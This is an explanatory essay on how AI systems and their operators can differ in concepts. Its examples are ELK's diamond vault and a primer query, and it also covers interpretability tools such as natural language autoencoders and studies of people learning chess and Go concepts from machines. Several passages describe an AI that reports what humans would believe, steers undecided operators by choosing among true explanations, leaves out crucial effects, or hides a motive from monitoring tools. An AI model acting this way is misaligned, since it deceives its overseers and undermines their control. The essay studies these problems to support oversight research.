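Soares illustrated the problem with a system that programmers train to produce diamond. The programmers think of matter as atoms, so they label each training example with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. Later the system discovers nuclear physics and adopts a model that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, so the tool no longer finds any atoms.

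The system now counts no diamond in any outcome its new model predicts, so its choices depend on the tiny remaining chance that the old model is right. Suppose it puts that chance at one in a million and has two plans to choose from. One would make 1,000 tonnes of diamond if the new model is right and none if the old one is. The other would make one gram, but only if the old model is right. The system values the 1,000-tonne plan at zero and the one-gram plan at a millionth of a gram, so it chooses the one-gram plan and almost certainly makes no diamond.

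The programmers would want the system to work out that a nucleus with six protons is what they meant by a carbon atom. It could ask them, but programmers who have never heard of protons can't answer without an explanation. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* adds that if the system's definition of "programmer" also depends on carbon atoms, it may not be able to find anyone to ask. The entry predicts that such problems will arise long before AI systems discover new physics, because a system may change how it represents diamonds merely for efficiency.

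### What the vault's owners can't see

Even a system that understands people's concepts may not use them to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond. The system predicts what a camera would show after each of many sequences of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

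Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. The system must in some sense have information about the swap or tampering, since it predicted the video correctly, but people watching the video see only a diamond.

The owners want to ask whether the diamond is still there. They can train another part of the system, a "reporter", to answer such questions, but only on cases where they are confident of the answer themselves. The reporter might become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which translates the system's internal information into human concepts. Or it might become a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

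| What happens | What the video shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber steals it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the camera | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| The system swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

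People can check the first three cases, and both reporters get them right, so training gives both the same score. The reporters differ only on the perfect fake, which people can't label correctly. If people mislabel any training cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two. One person could run the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. This would penalise a reporter that gives the answers the onlookers would give, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. That reporter would miss an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a transistor effect no one understands. AI assistants could teach people more science, but perhaps not as fast as the vault system learns. People could also adopt the system's model of the world,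 but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method as soon as they found one plausible situation in which it failed, so they did not show that real reporters would become simulators. They thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly. They also thought people might quickly recognise the right match between the system's model and their own concepts if they saw it.

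### How a query can leave out what matters

The same problem can arise when the system writes a query. Suppose a system painting cars has to choose between two primers, one of which will slowly change roadside soil in a way that people have no concept for. The system asks the operator to choose primer A or B, and mentions that B is cheaper. The operator understands every word and honestly answers B, but the query left out the difference that made the choice important.

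If developers train the system on operators' ratings of how clear its queries are, queries in familiar terms will probably score better than queries that introduce a strange idea. Operators who don't know about the effect on the soil can't mark a query down for leaving it out. Like the human simulator, the system would learn to describe the choice as the operator already sees it, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone.

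Such a query can do more harm than not asking, because the system may treat the answer as permission. It would be more honest for the system to tell the operator that primer B has a lasting effect on soil that it can't explain in familiar terms. The operator could then choose primer A without understanding the effect. This works only if there is an alternative without such effects, and a very capable system might find them in every option.

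### Three kinds of concept gap

Sometimes the operator lacks a word but can learn it. Programmers who know about atoms could learn within minutes that an atom has a nucleus and that carbon's nucleus has six protons. If the system then asked whether to count such nuclei as carbon, they would say yes. The main drawback is the time this takes. If an ordinary query takes two minutes to answer, an hour-long explanation takes as long as 30 queries. Experiments can test how well people learn concepts from machines.

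In other cases, the operator can follow the consequences but not the concept. The vault's owner may never understand the effect in the transistors, but can easily see that the plan would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place, which is enough to reject the plan.

The gap is hardest to close when the operator has no settled preference. Arbital gives the example of chimpanzees. People are used to caring about whole human minds, but minds have parts, and chimpanzees have only some of them. They can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. A system that has to protect "persons", and now describes them by their brain regions and abilities, must either include chimpanzees or leave them out. Knowing every fact about their brains doesn't settle how much to care about them. If the system asks the operator whether to include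 them, its explanation may create the operator's preference.

### When the explanation decides the answer

Arbital's other example is carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. A system making diamond might ask whether carbon-14 counts. It could tell the operator that carbon-14 forms the same kind of chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, or that it is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen. Both statements are true, but an operator who has never thought about the question might say yes after the first and no after the second. Here the system could mention both, but a more complicated choice may involve hundreds of relevant facts, and someone has to decide which ones to mention.

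Suppose the system has ten true explanations to choose from, and each has a 30% chance of leading an undecided operator to say yes, independently of the others. An explanation picked at random gets a yes 30% of the time. If the system can predict the operator's reactions and picks an explanation that will work whenever there is one, it gets a yes with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97,

or 97%, without telling a single lie. If the operator is firmly opposed, so that each explanation has only a 1% chance of success, the same method gets a yes about 10% of the time. Operators are therefore easiest to steer when they have no settled preference.

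A system can steer people without aiming for a particular answer. Arbital lists as an open problem how to explain things to programmers "without putting the programmers inside an argmax". An argmax is a search for whatever scores highest, here on a measure of how well the system has explained something. If the measure is whether operators say they understand, the system may choose words that make them feel they understand when they don't.

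One possible solution is a system that is indifferent to what the operator concludes, but Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that such a system couldn't explain anything new and unintuitive. A good explainer is trying to change the listener's beliefs, so it notices where the listener is confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Changing people's beliefs can change what they want, even if they only learn plain facts, so Byrnes also rejects penalising a system for any change in people's values.

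Byrnes also doubts that there is a principled line between counsel and manipulation, because people tend to say "counsel" when they approve of the influence and "manipulation" when they don't. A system could instead aim for what a person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to train a system to do this. These are arguments about future systems with brain-like motivations, not experimental results. Even a blurred line can leave clear cases on either side; for example, hiding the radioactivity of carbon-14 from someone buying a ring is plainly wrong.

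Christiano and colleagues suggested a way to protect people from manipulation that they can't detect. In their example, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert, and five years later that person decides to spend their time making paperclips. The person sees nothing wrong with how they decided this. But if they had seen almost any other advert, they would have thought it a bad idea, which is a reason to distrust the decision.

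A system could apply the same test to its queries by giving different explanations to different operators. If the answers depend on the explanation, the operators probably have no settled preference, and the system should choose something it can undo. But the majority isn't always right. If only one explanation in ten mentions radioactivity, the operator who receives it may disagree with the rest because they are better informed. Christiano and colleagues raised a similar problem with their own proposal. If most unfamiliar atmospheres slowly drove people mad, the typical outcome would be the wrong one to trust.

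### Asking about what people already understand

A system can often avoid the unfamiliar concept by asking about consequences, as with the poisonous paint. This works when the system reports the consequences honestly and people already care about them, but it doesn't help when people have no view on the consequences either.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that "narrow" questions, which already mean something to people and have a clear answer for anyone who knows the facts, are enough for using powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions about what they want until later. It should also be obvious in a future that is going well that people are alive and healthy, so if this has become unclear, something has already gone wrong.

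Suppose an operator asks for a strawberry and the system builds one atom by atom. It may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. But the operator can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, and whether that plant descended from one that existed before the system did anything unusual. An operator who insists on a strawberry with this history doesn't have to say which arrangements of atoms qualify.

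Systems can also avoid some questions by sticking to typical cases. One proposal on Arbital is to give a system a simple definition of "burrito" that fits the examples but includes as little else as possible. A system with a similar definition of diamond would use ordinary carbon and wouldn't need to ask about carbon-14.

Narrow questions can work even when people's concepts are wrong. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, people blame flu on miasma, or bad air, while the AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the system should say that miasma was present, because the word refers, however badly, to something real that causes such outbreaks. It should say that miasma was not the cause if someone poisoned the guests.

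By design, the approach leaves some things unreported. Suppose tiny machines in a man's brain make him answer "7" when asked for a random number. A narrow reporter may attribute his answer to chance, because people expect no other explanation. Such questions also wouldn't reveal the marketer's manipulation, so Christiano and colleagues proposed a separate protection against it.

Postponing the hard questions depends on further assumptions, including that AI systems can keep people safe fairly easily while pursuing complex plans. Some decisions also can't wait. If a company is about to clear a forest where chimpanzees live, the forest may be gone before anyone answers the question of how much the chimpanzees matter.

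### Whether different minds find the same concepts

Concept gaps would be smaller if people and AI systems tended to learn similar concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique of his work, summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If it is true, a system that discovers nuclear physics should still have a concept that corresponds to "diamond", and people should be able to learn many of the concepts that the system discovers first.

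*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when such a translation is certain to exist. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. A variable is "natural" if it accounts for everything that separate parts of the observations have in common and can be worked out from any one of those parts.

The bias of a bent coin nearly meets the theorem's conditions. Once an observer knows the bias, the first thousand flips provide no more information about the next thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate the bias well. If another observer uses different variables to explain what the two sets of flips have in common, it must be possible to calculate the bias from those variables. The theorem still holds approximately when a variable nearly meets the conditions. Without further assumptions, no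 broader conditions guarantee a translation.

The theorem assumes that the agents already make the same predictions. A system far more capable than its operators can predict things they can't, and it may do so using the concepts they lack. Even when a translation exists, it can be far too long for a person to follow.

Researchers have tested whether different AI models learn the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that a network's size can inflate the scores used to measure this similarity. After they corrected for size, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared. The models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items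 differed. For example, two models might both place cats next to dogs, but one might place them closer together than the other.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers of the networks. Whether the networks converge overall therefore remains an open question.

AI models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. They seem to agree with people most about concrete things. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared the colours that people and vision-language models, which handle both images and text, associate with words. The best models often matched people's choices for food, plants and animals, such as bananas, pumpkins and pigs, but the models' choices differed sharply from people's for the words "danger",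 "hope" and "feminism".

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models understand abstract concepts more as people do. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) examined 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Models tended to agree more with people if the models had larger internal representations, could handle longer texts, or had been trained to follow instructions. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and 21 models associate with abstract concepts. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer feelings and inner states. They agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

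Correct answers don't prove that a system shares people's concepts. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and older models, including OpenAI's o3, gave to explain puzzles made of coloured grids. People's rules usually described objects, while the models' rules more often described individual cells, rows or columns. Only about 7% of people's correct answers rested on a wrong or unintended rule, and the models relied on the intended ideas much less often than people did. An operator and a system with different concepts could likewise agree on every past case but disagree about the next one.

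The weaker agreement on abstract concepts matters because many questions about values depend on words such as "harm" and "freedom". But a system can use people's concepts even if its own concepts differ. A model that connects "hope" mainly with other words may still predict very well when people will use the word. This ability may depend on what the system learned from. Today's language models learn from human writing, whereas a system that learned mainly from scientific instruments might share fewer concepts with its operators.

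## Experiments in teaching people concepts found by machines

People can learn at least some concepts from machines. Four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, got better at certain puzzles after studying examples from AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. Professional Go players have also improved since superhuman programs appeared. But chess and Go players already know that they want to win, whereas an operator answering a question may have to decide what the system should aim for.

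### Four champions and a chess program

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations of a game. The researchers took a continuation that it preferred and a worse one from the same position, and recorded the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it evaluates each position. They then searched for a vector v such that

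v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the activations from the preferred continuation and z⁻ those from the worse one. Such a vector picks out something that AlphaZero's favoured plans have and the inferior ones lack. The method favours vectors with few non-zero entries, which represent simpler concepts.

The researchers used two filters to remove concepts that weren't worth showing to a grandmaster. The first tested for novelty. They extracted common patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human patterns did. The second tested whether the concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then found the right moves in other positions that used the same concept.

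Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The study also had no control group, so the players may have improved through practice alone, or the second set may have been easier. In the PNAS version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) called the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

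The second filter removed the concepts that were hardest to teach, so the grandmasters' success shows that some machine concepts are learnable, but not how many. The "student" in that filter was a neural network, which may differ from a person in which concepts it learns easily. The players also only had to find AlphaZero's move, whereas an operator who learned how a primer changes the soil would still have to decide whether the change was acceptable.

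Other evidence from chess suggests that a network's most useful concepts may be the least familiar to people. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may still contain these concepts in a form that the researchers' methods didn't detect.

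### What Go players learned from superhuman programs

Go provides evidence from many more people. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals were soon training with programs of similar strength. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these became more closely associated with good play.

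Some of this improvement could be imitation. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 749,190 moves and found that players improved most early in the game and agreed more often with a program's suggestions. Openings are the easiest part to memorise because the same positions recur. But the essayist Henrik Karlsson, summarising the study by Shin and colleagues, reported that only about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's choice. Players who made those moves may have learned a general idea, or they may have copied a pattern without knowing why it works.

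Professionals seem to have learned more once programs showed their analysis as well as their moves. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), an earlier study of 1.3 million moves, found that professionals began to play more like AI when this analysis became available. Players with access to these programs improved at that point, while those without access did not. This was not a randomised experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

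Using a machine's idea in new situations, without the machine's help, is a stronger sign of understanding. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program's games showed that KataGo often fails to detect when a large ring of its own stones is in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned from these games how to exploit the weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer assistance. He had to adapt the idea to each new game, so memorised moves would not have been enough. However, the result involved only one expert and a single idea, and he got immediate feedback on whether it worked.

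### Giving a concept a new word

Another approach is to invent a word for a concept and have the model explain what the word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each new word, the researchers gave the model example answers with a certain property, such as flattery, and adjusted only that word's numbers until the word made the model produce answers like them.

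The new words could be combined to ask for several properties at once. In a test with three properties (short answers, answers containing numbers, and a more complex one called "likely"), the new words worked better than putting examples in the prompt, especially in combinations that included "likely".

The researchers also gave the model a questionnaire about each word, asking, for example, what kinds of responses the word describes. For a word they had trained to produce incorrect answers, the model's replies described its meaning as incorrect answers. Not every question produced a useful reply, so the researchers used a second model, Gemini, to summarise all the replies. To check such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues put them into a prompt in place of the new word and tested whether the model behaved the same way.

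A description can pass this test and still mean nothing to a person. The researchers found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that had the same effect on a model as the new word, although people would see no connection. One was "lack", which made answers shorter. If a system used such a word to explain a distinction in a question to its operator, another AI model might respond correctly while the operator misunderstood the question.

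In these tests, people chose the concepts and could recognise a correct description of them. For a concept that only the system has, the system would also have to supply the examples, and the operator could not independently check that the description fits.

### Tools that translate internal activity into text

A system's query can leave out the distinction that made the choice important, as with the two primers. Researchers are developing tools that could reveal such omissions by translating a model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to know in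 advance what the activation means.

They measured success as

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

where a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their tools for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can score well without making sense to people. In early experiments, some turned into garbled text while the score rose. The researchers avoided this by first training the tool on readable summaries written by another Claude model. Starting from familiar language makes the text easier to read but may favour familiar concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a model may be unable to put some of the information in its activations into words. The reconstruction would probably miss any such information.

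The descriptions capture things that affect a model's behaviour. Before Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. The model then followed the new rhyme about half the time.

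The tool can also reveal things people hadn't thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The tool's descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The discovery was unexpected but involved no unfamiliar concept.

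### How far people can trust the translations

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the tool named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several words of the text were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check the tool's claims about a model's reasoning.

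The tool that describes a model's activations can also miss things. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the descriptions of its activations at neighbouring words didn't include this suspicion. An operator therefore couldn't assume that a query was complete just because the tool had found nothing missing.

In another experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. With the tool but without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. It succeeded less than 3% of the time without the tool, even when it could use other methods of inspecting the model.

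A small model can have information in its activations that it can't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. This is a mild but real case of the reporter problem, in which a system has information that its answers don't reveal. The much larger Claude Opus 4.8 could judge these things well from the text alone, so it needed the descriptions less.

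Bazzani and Mossing tried to make the tool more truthful by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones throughout training, but its descriptions became vaguer. For a text about a Korean language event that gave out Cornell gift cards, the original tool wrongly placed the event at other universities, while the retrained one referred to a "likely university setting". Using such training only for a short period at the end reduced false claims without making the descriptions much vaguer. Developers who reward accuracy in a system's questions could run into the same problem, since the system can avoid errors by telling its operator very little.

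More training doesn't reliably help either. The tool's scores on all the tests improved at first, but it later got worse at identifying the period of a book and at describing how the model had solved a maths problem, even as its reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information useful to people does little to help reconstruct an activation, so other details displace it.

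Studies disagree on whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly level in their Claude models, but Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that invented details increased with ordinary training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. Their alternative scores a description by how well it identifies the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth of false claims and kept the descriptions just as informative.

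Operators may also want to know what a decision depended on, such as whether the system would still have recommended primer B if the primer had no effect on the soil. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools of this kind, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the written transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

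People can ask a different kind of tool such questions directly. *LatentQA* describes a method for training a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question changed their own version's scores by around 10%, and that it sometimes gave confident but made-up answers. A direct question also gives the tool a hint, so if someone asks about soil, it may produce a plausible answer about soil whether or not the activations contain one. A third kind of tool, the "J++ lens", reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it is more reliable than earlier versions, but they describe the work as preliminary.

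In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, announced that it had shifted its focus to methods that could improve safety within about 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The need for such tools is growing, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. A system that writes out less of its reasoning also gives its operators less material for checking whether its questions are complete.

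These tools also take a lot of computation and reading time. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (fragments of words) for each token it examines. Applied to every token of a 10,000-token transcript, it would produce about 5 million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read them. Another AI system would have to pick out the important parts, so the process would again depend on a filter.

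### What it costs to teach a concept

Translation helps most when ordinary words can express the distinction. Otherwise, someone has to teach the operator a new concept, which takes far longer than the seconds people spent on each approval prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time but don't report how long it was. Go professionals have been studying with superhuman programs for years.

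A lesson can still be worthwhile if the concept comes up often. Suppose each answer takes two minutes once the operator understands the concept, and the lesson takes L minutes. Over Q queries, the average time per query is

2 + L / Q

The table shows this average in minutes for three invented lesson lengths.

| Queries that use the concept | 20-minute lesson | 3-hour lesson | 40-hour course |
|---|---|---|---|
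| 1 | 22 | 182 | 2,402 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 242 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

A three-hour lesson is a lot of time to spend on a single query, but if the operator uses the concept 100 times, the lesson adds less than two minutes to each answer. A company that paints thousands of cars might therefore train someone to understand the primer's effect on soil, but would be unlikely to do so for one car.

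Lessons take up more of the operator's time if the system keeps finding new concepts. At five concepts a week and three hours each, they would take 15 hours a week. Five operators could learn one concept each, but a query that involved two of the concepts might need an operator who understood both. The system might also refine a concept after teaching it, as the diamond-making system did when it discovered nuclear physics, so earlier lessons could become misleading.

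Operators could share the work by teaching each other, if the concept isn't lost as they pass it on. In *Hybrid Social Learning in Human-Algorithm Cultural Transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), people solved planning problems in a chain, each learning from the player before. When an algorithm took one of the places, the next person did better, but the improvement soon disappeared further down the chain. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025) found that people could understand a machine's strategy and pass it on if the strategy was learnable, hard to discover without the machine and clearly better than the alternatives.

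The last condition may be hard to meet for queries. A chess player who understands an idea wins more games, but an operator who approves the wrong primer may not learn of the damaged soil for years, if ever. Neither the chess nor the Go studies tested whether people who had learned a machine's concept could use it to answer an AI system's queries. An employer could check this with practice queries, as airports test screeners with fake weapons, but someone would first have to know the right answers.
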